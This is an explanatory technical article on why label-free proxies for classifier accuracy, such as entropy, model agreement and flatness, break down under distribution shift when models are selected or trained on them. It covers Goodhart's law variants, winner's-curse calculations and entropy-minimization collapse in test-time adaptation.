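# How label-free proxies for accuracy fail when models are selected or trained on them

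## Label-free proxies, distribution shift and Goodhart's law

A label-free proxy is a score that people use in place of a machine-learning model's accuracy when they have no correct answers to check the model against. People usually need one because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A proxy can track accuracy well among existing models but stop tracking it once someone searches for the model with the best score or trains a model to raise the score. Goodhart's law is the general name for this kind of failure.

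Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a second hospital, with different scanners and patients, wants to use it. The second hospital has thousands of images but no diagnoses for them, because labelling takes radiologists' time. The developers have fifty versions of the classifier and must choose one to send. A wildlife researcher who moves an animal-recognition model to cameras in a new forest has the same problem.

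The fifty versions come from ten combinations of hyperparameters, with five checkpoints for each. Hyperparameters are settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's parameters) or the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The first hospital's labelled images are the source domain, and the second hospital's images are the target domain.

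The obvious version to send is the one that does best on source images held back from training. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) compared this method with a label-free score on six existing chest X-ray models. The measure of success was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With a small classifier trained on top of each model, the label-free score reached 0.943 for all three source datasets, which for six models means one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. Held-out source performance reached 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so it was as good as the label-free score or better in two cases out of three. The label-free score did better in all three only when the held-out source set was cut to fifty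 images. The test was small, with six models and one disease, but this is roughly the decision the second hospital faces.

No label-free score can estimate accuracy reliably under every kind of shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if further assumptions specify how labels depend on inputs in the target domain. For example, if the second hospital's images show more cloudy lungs, more of its patients may have pneumonia, with the disease looking the same as before. Alternatively, the mix of images may have changed while any given image carries the same chance of pneumonia as at the first hospital. The unlabelled images can be identical in both cases even though the classifier's error rate differs,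 so the same estimator cannot be right in both.

### Confidence, agreement and flatness

Every proxy therefore rests on an assumption, and each of the three main families has its own.

Confidence scores are computed from the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the possible answers. The most common one is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each class and the sum runs over all classes. If the classes are pneumonia, fluid around the lung and healthy, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11 (with natural logarithms). Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10, which occurs when all three are equal. The formula doesn't use the true diagnosis, so the entropy is also 0.11 when a classifier assigns 0.98 to the wrong disease and 0.01 to each of the other classes.

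Confidence-based estimates assume that confident predictions are more often correct, in the target domain as in the source domain. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern on artificially corrupted images. Garg and colleagues used it to estimate accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of source images, they find the confidence threshold that 90% of source images exceed, and their estimate is the share of target images above that threshold. Overconfidence breaks the assumption, and *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li and Kamnitsas, 2026) notes that class imbalance often makes overconfidence worse. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a failure by adding white bars to chest X-rays, mostly those of sick patients,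 and training a classifier on these images. As they raised the share of test images in which the bars misled the classifier, the confidence-based estimates fell along with true performance but stayed too high.

Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, so measuring it requires no labels. It is informative about accuracy as long as models tend to make different mistakes, since two models that make the same mistakes agree perfectly. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for many neural networks, and target agreement against source agreement for pairs of them. Where the accuracies fell on a straight line, the agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can then fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. On Camelyon17,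 a set of tissue images from several hospitals, neither line fitted well. The share of variance explained (R²) was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, against 0.97 or more on the six datasets where the method worked.

Flatness describes how little the loss (the training error that the optimizer minimizes) rises when the parameters change slightly. Sharpness, its opposite, is often measured as the largest rise in loss within a small ball around the trained parameters. Computing the loss requires labels, which nearly always come from the source domain. Flatness counts as label-free here because it uses no target labels. Using it as a proxy assumes that a change of domain affects the loss much as a small change of parameters would, so that a model in a flat region loses little performance. This link is the least certain of the three. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*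 (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) says that the benefit of flatness is widely accepted when training and test data come from the same distribution, but unclear under shift, where one group of researchers found a negative correlation.

### How well the proxies predict when nobody optimizes them

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test to date. It computed ten label-free scores, none of them a flatness score, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, and measured the rank correlation between each score and true target accuracy. Nobody had chosen or trained the models to do well on any of the scores, so the results show the proxies under the easiest conditions. The table gives results for the thresholded confidence of Garg and colleagues and the agreement method of Baek and colleagues, along with the number of scores out of ten that had a correlation above 0.7.

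| Target data | Kind of shift | Confidence | Agreement | Scores above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | dataset collected anew | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| FMoW | satellite images, new times and regions | 0.964 | 0.859 | 4 |
| iWildCam | new wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| TerraInc | new wildlife cameras | 0.370 | 0.422 | 0 |
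| Camelyon17 | new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| CheXpert | worst-served patient group | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

The proxies are excellent on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, and earlier papers had tested them mostly on such data. On data from a new hospital or camera, they range from mediocre to inverted. A developer who ranked the Camelyon17 models by agreement would have tended to put the worse ones first.

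Some scores did work on Camelyon17. The best, with a correlation of 0.796, measures the distance between the mix of labels a model predicts on target data and the mix of true labels in the source data, and treats a small distance as a sign of high accuracy. The same score had a correlation of −0.922 on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour. This is probably because the CelebA target data consist mainly of blond men. A perfect classifier would predict "blond" nearly every time, which is far from the source mix, so its score would be poor. Without labels, the second hospital cannot tell which of these two situations it is in, which is how the impossibility result applies in practice. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes a related weakness. Most estimators take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, so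 a shift that biases the model's predictions also biases the evidence.

### Reading, selecting and training

People put a proxy to three uses, and each puts more optimization pressure on it than the one before.

The mildest use of a proxy is to estimate the accuracy of one finished model, as a hospital does when it monitors a classifier already in service. The estimate can be wrong, but nobody has selected or trained the model to raise it. Flühmann and colleagues found that confidence-based estimates of accuracy were off by 0.7 percentage points on average for patients like those in the training data, and by about 5 points at other hospitals. They also found that every method performed poorly when the share of sick patients changed.

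The second use is selection, which means computing the score for all fifty candidates and keeping the one that scores best. This makes the proxy a selection objective. The selection pressure on it grows with the number of candidates, because the best-scoring model in a larger pool is more likely to be one whose score overstates its accuracy.

Training on a proxy changes the model itself, through the score's gradient or reward. Wang and colleagues' method, Tent, adjusts a small part of a classifier to lower the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled target images. When a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers was applied to handwritten digits, Tent cut its error from 18.2% to 8.2%. When one trained on handwritten digits was applied to house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Entropy training can also make a model collapse, so that it gives almost every input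 the same answer.

For a training run, pressure means the number of steps or the distance from the starting model. A common measure of distance is the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where q is the old probability of each answer and p is the new one. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If a prediction moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the KL divergence is 0.60.

A high correlation over existing models is good evidence for the first use and weak evidence for the other two. Suppose entropy perfectly ranks fifty classifiers by accuracy, with lower entropy meaning higher accuracy. Now add a classifier that labels every X-ray "healthy" with near-total certainty, and suppose it has both the lowest entropy and the lowest accuracy. The rank correlation is still 0.88 because it averages over all fifty-one models, but selection depends only on the few with the lowest entropy,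 so a search for the lowest entropy picks the least accurate model.

A proxy's average correlation with accuracy can also hide where it fails. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers under many hyperparameter settings and tested whether scores computed from source data, such as sharpness, could predict how much accuracy each classifier would lose on corrupted images. Several scores had favourable average correlations. But for one of the architectures, many scores ranked pairs of runs that differed only in learning rate about as well as chance, so they would help a developer tune the learning rate much less than the average suggests. They did better on runs that differed only in weight decay.

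Training adds a further difficulty because it can produce models unlike any used to measure the correlation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary "base" behaviour. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator mixes a few self-driving cars with human drivers. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under normal driving. When they trained the self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under normal driving. Situations that are rare under the base behaviour contribute almost nothing to the correlation, so the proxy and the goal can differ greatly in those situations even when the correlation is high.

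### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." Strathern wrote the more familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026).

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that fit that description, three of which matter for choosing and training models.

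- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so a search for high scores also finds high noise. Among fifty checkpoints, the one with the lowest entropy owes part of its lead to luck in which target images the developers happened to collect.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range and not at the extremes. A wide search over learning rates turns up a model whose entropy is almost zero because it calls every patient healthy.
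- **Causal.** Someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. A developer rescales one candidate's outputs before the comparison, so that every probability moves closer to 0 or 1; its entropy drops and not one of its answers changes.

The fourth variant, adversarial Goodhart, involves another party with its own aims, such as a vendor who knows how the hospital will rank bids.

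In the simple regressional case of Goodhart's law, where noise is the same size for every candidate, the top-scoring model performs worse than its score suggests but still has the highest expected accuracy. In the extremal case, it can be the worst candidate. Manheim and Garrabrant also note that selection alone can cause the regressional and extremal effects, while the causal effect requires an intervention. Picking among fifty finished checkpoints therefore carries the first two risks. Training on the score carries all three, because gradient descent changes the parameters in whatever way lowers the entropy fastest, whether or not the answers improve.

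Goodhart's law does not specify how much a proxy can be optimized before it fails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate that point in advance, and concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. The argument concerns systems meant to satisfy human preferences, which no one can specify exactly. A classifier's accuracy is easier to define, and researchers who hold back the target labels until the end can at least find out afterwards where the proxy stopped tracking accuracy.

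## How searching for the highest score selects the proxy's errors

When a developer picks the classifier with the highest proxy score, that score usually overstates the classifier's accuracy, even if the proxy is right on average over all the candidates. This is because picking the highest score tends to favor both classifiers that are more accurate and classifiers whose accuracy the proxy overestimates. More of the winner's lead is real when the candidates differ widely in accuracy and the proxy's errors are small.

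### The best of N candidates

A candidate's score is P = A + E, where A is its true target accuracy in percent and E is the proxy's error. Suppose accuracy has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution across candidates, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The error is independent of accuracy and also normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. A developer draws N candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

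The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 25 + 25 = 50 and a standard deviation of 7.07. On average, the highest of N scores lies κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ depends only on N. It is 0 for one candidate, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for calculating these values. The winner's expected score is therefore 60 + 7.07κ.

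The remaining step is to work out how much of a high score is accuracy. For normal variables, the expected accuracy of a candidate with score p is

E[A | P = p] = 60 + 25/(25 + 25) × (p − 60).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in accuracy. Here it is one half, so on average half of any lead over the mean is real and half is error. The winner's expected accuracy is 60 + 3.54κ. With a hundred candidates, its expected score is 77.7 and its expected accuracy is 68.9.

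*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same result for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. The result is a form of the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in the offspring. Hu and Tang also allow for an error that all candidates share. If the target images happen to be easy, for example, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same, so only errors that differ between candidates affect the choice.

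The 8.9-point gap between the winner's score and its accuracy is an example of regressional Goodhart. It makes the score a poor estimate of that accuracy, but searching still raises the winner's expected accuracy, which grows with κ. For large N, κ grows roughly as √(2 ln N), slowly but without limit.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects it, as in the formula above. The correction changes the choice of model only when some candidates' scores are more reliable than others. A candidate with a score of 75 and an error standard deviation of 5 has an expected accuracy of 67.5. One with a score of 72 and an error standard deviation of 2 has an expected accuracy of 70.3, so it is the better choice. But a developer must know how large the errors are to apply the correction, and measuring them requires target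 labels.

### Adding a few collapsed models

Suppose the candidates are wildlife classifiers that must distinguish a hundred equally common species. A collapsed model that calls every animal a deer is 1% accurate. Suppose also that 1% of the candidates have collapsed this way, and that each is so confident that it outscores every ordinary candidate. The other 99% are as before.

A single collapsed model in the pool is enough to win. The chance that N random candidates include none is 0.99^N, so the winner's expected accuracy becomes

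0.99^N × (60 + 3.54κ) + (1 − 0.99^N) × 1.

With ten candidates, the first bracket is 65.4 and 0.99^10 is 0.904. Ordinary winners contribute 59.2 and collapsed ones 0.1, for a total of 59.3.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score, none collapsed | Winner's expected accuracy, none collapsed | Chance of a collapsed model in the pool | Winner's expected accuracy, 1% collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
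| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 1.0% | 59.4 |
| 3 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 3.0% | 61.2 |
| 10 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 9.6% | 59.3 |
| 50 | 75.9 | 68.0 | 39.5% | 41.5 |
| 100 | 77.7 | 68.9 | 63.4% | 25.8 |

When 1% of models have collapsed, the search does best with three or four candidates. With ten, it does slightly worse than picking a model at random. The difference between the second and third columns is regressional Goodhart, and the drop from the third column to the last is extremal Goodhart. The 25.8 is an average of two very different outcomes, and no single search ends near it. With a hundred candidates, about 37% of searches end with a model that is around 69% accurate, and the other 63% end with one that predicts only deer.

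As in the earlier example with fifty-one classifiers, the rank correlation between score and accuracy falls only slightly, from about 0.69 without the collapsed models to 0.64 with them. Making collapse rarer delays the turning point but doesn't remove it. The best pool size is about 23 if one candidate in a thousand collapses, and about 170 if one in ten thousand does.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports the same rise and fall. When a learned verifier (a model that judges whether an answer is correct) picked the best of N candidates, the true score peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the verifier's own scores kept rising. When an exact verifier checked the candidates by execution, the true score rose all the way to 0.83.

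### Why more unlabelled data does not help

The proxy's error has two parts, sampling noise and mismatch. Sampling noise is the difference between the score on the available images and the score on unlimited images from the same source. Mismatch is the difference between that unlimited-data score and the true accuracy. Adding more images reduces the sampling noise but not the mismatch.

Suppose the proxy is a model's average confidence, which varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 images, the noise has a standard deviation of 30/√100 = 3 points. A mismatch with a standard deviation of 4 points then brings the standard deviation of the total error to 5, as in the example above. Unlimited images would raise the expected accuracy of the highest-scoring of a hundred ordinary candidates from 68.9 to 69.8, and its score would still be 6.3 points too high. With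 1% of candidates collapsed, the winner's expected accuracy would rise only from 25.8 to 26.2, because a model that labels every image a deer stays just as confident when it is tested on more images.

Unlabelled images are usually plentiful, so most of the error in practice is mismatch. With 10,000 images, the noise in this example falls to 0.3 points, but the mismatch is still 4 points.

Even perfect knowledge of the target images can leave it unclear which model to choose. Suppose 5% of patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, and 80% of sick and 10% of healthy patients there have cloudy X-rays. At the second hospital, 45% of X-rays are cloudy. If the disease looks the same there but is more common (label shift), half of the second hospital's patients have pneumonia. If cloudy and clear X-rays each carry the same risk as at the first hospital (covariate shift), only 14% have it. The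 developers must choose between a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia whenever the X-ray is cloudy and a collapsed one that calls everybody healthy.

| Classifier | Accuracy under label shift | Accuracy under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses pneumonia if the X-ray is cloudy | 85% | 68% |
| Calls everybody healthy | 50% | 86% |

Garg and colleagues show that a developer who knows which kind of shift has occurred can estimate accuracy on the target data by reweighting the errors on source data. Under covariate shift, the developer weights each error by how common its input is in the target domain relative to the source domain. Under label shift, the developer does the same with its label. A developer who uses the wrong weights gets the wrong accuracy, however many images they use.

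*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. A label-free rule that keeps these sets reliable for every class, however the labels have shifted, must make them larger than necessary in some cases. The paper attributes this to the unseen labels, not to a poor estimate of the input distribution. Target labels remove the uncertainty, but halving the permitted error in the rule's thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

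### Overfitting a labelled validation set

A search can also overfit a validation set that has labels. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) is the classic account. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each. On each dataset, they tuned a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to lower its cross-validation error (the average error on parts of the data held out in turn). Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the search began to fit the hyperparameters to chance features of the sample.

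With more hyperparameters, the search had more ways to raise the selection score by chance. On thirteen benchmark datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a simple classifier with a flexible version that had a separate setting for each input feature. The flexible version contains the simple one as a special case, so with ideal settings it can't be worse, but it was significantly better on only one dataset. On heart-disease data it had the better selection score but a higher test error, 22.8% against 16.7% for the simple version.

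Selecting on labelled accuracy can fail in a similar way to selecting on a label-free proxy, but the errors have a different source. For any fixed model, accuracy on random labelled target images equals its true accuracy on average. The error is all sampling noise, which shrinks toward zero as images are added. When Cawley and Talbot enlarged the validation set from 64 examples to 256, the chosen hyperparameters clustered much more closely around the best ones. When Hu and Tang used 16 labelled questions to choose between instructions for language models, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

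Overfitting of this kind is now mostly mild. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed several large collections of hyperparameter searches. Of the searches that had at some point found a measurable improvement over the starting configuration, about 60% ended with a configuration at least as good on test data as any the search had previously ranked first. About 10% ended with one worse than the starting configuration. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation made losses rarer and smaller.

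Labels also rule out the extremal failure in the wildlife example. The model that predicts deer for every image gets about one in a hundred labelled images right, so it has no chance of being selected.

A proxy can still select models better than a few labels can. Cawley and Talbot argue that a slightly biased criterion with little noise can choose better than an unbiased one with a lot of noise. Estimating an accuracy of 60% from a hundred labelled images gives a standard error of 4.9 points, almost the same as the proxy's error in the worked example. Among ordinary candidates, that proxy is therefore about as informative as a hundred target labels, and a developer with only twenty should get better results from the proxy. However, the proxy can miss collapsed candidates, which twenty labels would expose.

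### When a search stays harmless

Adding candidates to a pool can raise the highest score but never lower it. So if expected accuracy never falls as the score rises, a larger search never lowers the selected model's accuracy on average. In the first example, expected accuracy rises by half a point for every point of score. When the collapsed models are included, it drops to 1% at the highest scores.

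If the error is independent of accuracy, the winner is on average at least as accurate as a random pick from the pool, whatever the distribution of the errors. This is because each point of accuracy adds a point to the score, which gives more accurate candidates a better chance of winning. An expected accuracy of 25.8 is possible only because the error depends on accuracy. The collapsed models have the largest errors because they combine very high confidence with very low accuracy.

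A random pick may also be bad. In Hu and Tang's experiments, after a model had rewritten its first one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. Hu and Tang also prove that if all proposed changes are equally harmful and each round uses fresh test questions, a loop that keeps whatever scores better will slowly get worse while recording a gain every time it accepts a change.

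When errors are independent of accuracy, the outcome of a very wide search depends on the tails of both distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains why. If accuracy and error are both normal, a very high score most likely combines a fairly large amount of each. If both have heavy tails, one extreme value is more likely than two large ones, so the top score comes almost entirely from accuracy or almost entirely from error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the top score almost always comes from error, and the winner's expected accuracy falls back to the pool's average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this analysis to language models trained on learned rewards.

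El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several combinations of tails. They looked at the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top-scoring candidates, as selection becomes stricter. Goodhart's law is weak in their terms if this correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative. Maier and colleagues list a third case, benign, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimization remains useful. (A power law is a distribution with a very heavy tail.)

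| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Expected goal as selection becomes stricter | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising | Weak |
| Uniform between two limits | Exponential | Rises, then levels off | Weak |
| Uniform between two limits | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Keeps rising | Benign |
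| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Eventually falls | Strong |

"Weak" is a slightly misleading name for the first row, which is the worked example without collapsed models. The correlation among the top candidates goes to zero because their scores are nearly the same, but the winner's expected accuracy keeps rising.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the second and third rows are the closest to model selection. When errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole pool. At a correlation of 0.99, that limit is 14%. Keeping the best of fifty candidates means selecting the top 2%, which would require a correlation of 0.9998.

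All five rows assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is the assumption label-free proxies are most likely to violate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that without independence, the expected goal can fall without limit. This can happen when the error's tail is heaviest where the goal is worst, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

Dependence between a proxy's error and true accuracy can make stricter selection harmful, even when it makes the proxy more accurate. The following example adapts one from a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* to classifiers. Suppose accuracy has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, as before, and the error is independent of accuracy with a standard deviation of 10 points. Models that score above 65 then have an average accuracy of 62.5%, and those that score above 75 average 64.0%,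 so stricter selection helps. If the error is removed for every model whose accuracy is more than five points from the mean, the averages become 63.7% and 61.7%, so raising the threshold now lowers average accuracy. This happens because an excellent model can now score above 75 only if its accuracy is above 75%, which is very rare, while a mediocre model can still do so with a large positive error.

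El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a content recommender whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations change a user's tastes. Across random settings of the recommender, the designers' measure of satisfaction correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Among 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on the designers' measure had a measured satisfaction of 61,099 but a true satisfaction of 986. The best available setting had a true satisfaction of 56,539.

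Entropy and agreement both have a best possible value, so the theorems about unlimited tails don't apply to them directly. With a wide enough search, the result depends on which models reach that value. Perfect classifiers that are certain of every answer have zero entropy and always agree with each other, but so do models that are certain every animal is a deer.

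## How entropy minimization collapses a classifier's predictions

Entropy minimization trains a classifier to be more confident in the predictions it already makes. This often raises accuracy at first, because it pushes images with similar features towards the same prediction. But if a distribution shift has biased the classifier towards one class, the training can increase that bias until nearly every input gets the same prediction. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes entropy minimization as the foundation of most methods for adapting a model to a changing stream of images, usually combined with other objectives. The failure is easiest to study in Tent, because it uses entropy minimization alone.

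### How Tent works

Tent needs a trained classifier and unlabelled target images, which arrive in batches. It changes only the network's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a standard range. For each channel (one of the features that a layer computes in parallel), a normalization layer calculates

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, γ is a scale and β is a shift. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. For each batch, Tent does the following:

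1. It recomputes μ and σ from the batch, replacing the values from the source data.
2. It runs the network and returns the predictions.
3. It calculates the average entropy of those predictions, and the gradient of that average with respect to every γ and β.
4. It moves every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. The new values apply from the next batch onwards.

The first step, recomputing the means and standard deviations, reduces error even without the rest of the method. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, Wang and colleagues report an error of 49.9% with this step alone and 44.0% with the full method.

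The Tent paper also points out that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the most likely class. Tent guards against this by using the same scale γ and shift β for all images in a batch, so it can't sharpen each prediction separately. But a whole batch also has a trivial solution, in which the model gives every image the same class with full certainty, and a shared shift makes this collapse easy to reach.

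Some of the original results already suggested that lower entropy does not always mean higher accuracy. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-100-C, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the change in entropy had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the true loss. Tent also brought no improvement on ImageNet-V2, even though ODP-Bench showed that ranking finished models by confidence on that dataset almost perfectly matches ranking them by accuracy.

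### The gradient strengthens existing answers

The simplest case is a classifier with two classes, deer and fox. It computes one number z for each photograph, called a logit, and the probability of "deer" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A positive logit means the classifier answers "deer", and a negative one means it answers "fox". The entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

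dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

Gradient descent moves z in the opposite direction to this derivative, so it adds a positive multiple of z p(1 − p). This has the same sign as z, so each step moves the logit further from zero, whatever the photograph shows.

With more than two classes, gradient descent on the entropy H changes the logit of class c in proportion to p_c(ln p_c + H), where p_c is the predicted probability of that class. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the changes are proportional to +0.168, −0.052 and −0.116, so only the logit of the most likely class increases.

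If each photograph had its own parameters, entropy minimization would make every prediction more confident without changing any answers, but when photographs share parameters, the answers can change. Suppose the classifier adds the same bias b to every logit, and training can change only b. Two photographs have logits of +1 and one has a logit of −0.5, so the classifier answers "deer" for the first two and "fox" for the third. Each photograph classified as "deer" pushes b up by 0.197 and the one classified as "fox" pushes it down by 0.118, for a net upward push of 0.276.

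| Bias | Logits of the deer photographs | Logit of the fox photograph | Net push on the bias | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | +0.276 | 0.609 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 | +0.371 | 0.582 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0 | +0.447 | 0.548 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | +0.537 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.50 | +0.495 | 0.286 |

When the bias passes 0.5, the classifier starts to call the fox a deer. From then on, lowering the entropy on any of the three photographs raises the bias further, and nothing in the objective lowers it. The average entropy falls throughout, even though the entropy on the fox photograph rises until its predicted label changes.

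If the third photograph shows a fox, accuracy has dropped from 100% to 67%, but if it shows a deer at an odd angle, accuracy has risen from 67% to 100%. The gradient is the same in both cases, so entropy minimization can either raise or lower a classifier's accuracy.

Whether a small bias grows also depends on how confident the predictions are. Take two photographs with logits of +1 and two with logits of −1. The pushes cancel exactly, but if the bias drifts up to 0.1, the deer side pushes with 0.206 per photograph and the fox side with only 0.185, so the bias grows. With logits of +2 and −2, the same drift gives 0.204 against 0.215, and the bias shrinks back to zero. This is because the push is strongest at a logit of about 1.5, or 82% confidence, and weakens beyond it. In this simple model, a small bias therefore tends to shrink when predictions are confident and grow when they are less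 confident, and corruption makes them less confident.

### Larger logits and a dominant class

According to *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a model can lower the entropy of its predictions without learning anything useful, either by making its logits larger or by aligning the logits of all images with one dominant class.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than one lowers the entropy without changing the predicted class. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.83, and multiplying them by five reduces it to 0.04. With two classes, if z is the difference between the original logits, s > 0 is the scaling factor and p is the probability of one class after scaling, the entropy for each image changes with s at a rate of −s z² p(1 − p). This rate is never positive, so increasing s never raises the entropy for any image. Scaling alone doesn't affect accuracy,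 but it makes entropy useless as an estimate of accuracy and makes the classifier confident in its wrong answers.

Aligning the logits with one class does change the answers, as the shared bias did. Chen and colleagues tracked both effects while Tent adapted a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to photographs with heavy artificial snow. The logits grew rapidly. They also measured how long the average logit vector is compared with the individual ones. This ratio, which approaches 1 when all images get the same logits, rose as accuracy fell.

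### Where the tilt comes from

A classifier's predictions can be biased toward some classes before any adaptation. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that this prediction bias is the root cause of collapse. They compared the share of images a classifier assigned to a class before and after entropy minimization, using images held out from adaptation. The Camelyon17 classifier in the table was trained to recognize tumours in tissue images from hospital 2.

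| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-C, heavy fog | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 5, the adapted classifier missed every tumour. In the fog example, the classifier labelled a quarter of all photographs as geysers before adaptation, probably because fog looks like steam, and nearly all of them afterwards.

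Nielen and colleagues explain this with clusters. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and images of the same class form a cluster. The final layer draws boundaries between the clusters. Under a distribution shift, some clusters drift and partly merge, but the boundaries don't move because Tent doesn't change the final layer. At hospital 5, more than half of the tumour images had crossed into the region for normal tissue. Entropy minimization moves nearby images in similar ways, so it tightens the merged group on one side of the boundary instead of separating it.

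When Nielen and colleagues removed the bias by giving each predicted class equal weight in the entropy loss, none of the hospital pairs collapsed, which is the best evidence that the bias causes the collapse. With plain Tent, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance, on a substantial share of the pairs. These failures are not visible in the average over all pairs, where Tent raised a ResNet-50's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on each class) from 87.4% to 87.9%.

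A classifier that is biased before adaptation does not always collapse, however. At hospital 4, the classifier initially predicted "normal" too often, and entropy minimization nearly removed the excess. Four examples are too few to determine how much initial bias leads to collapse.

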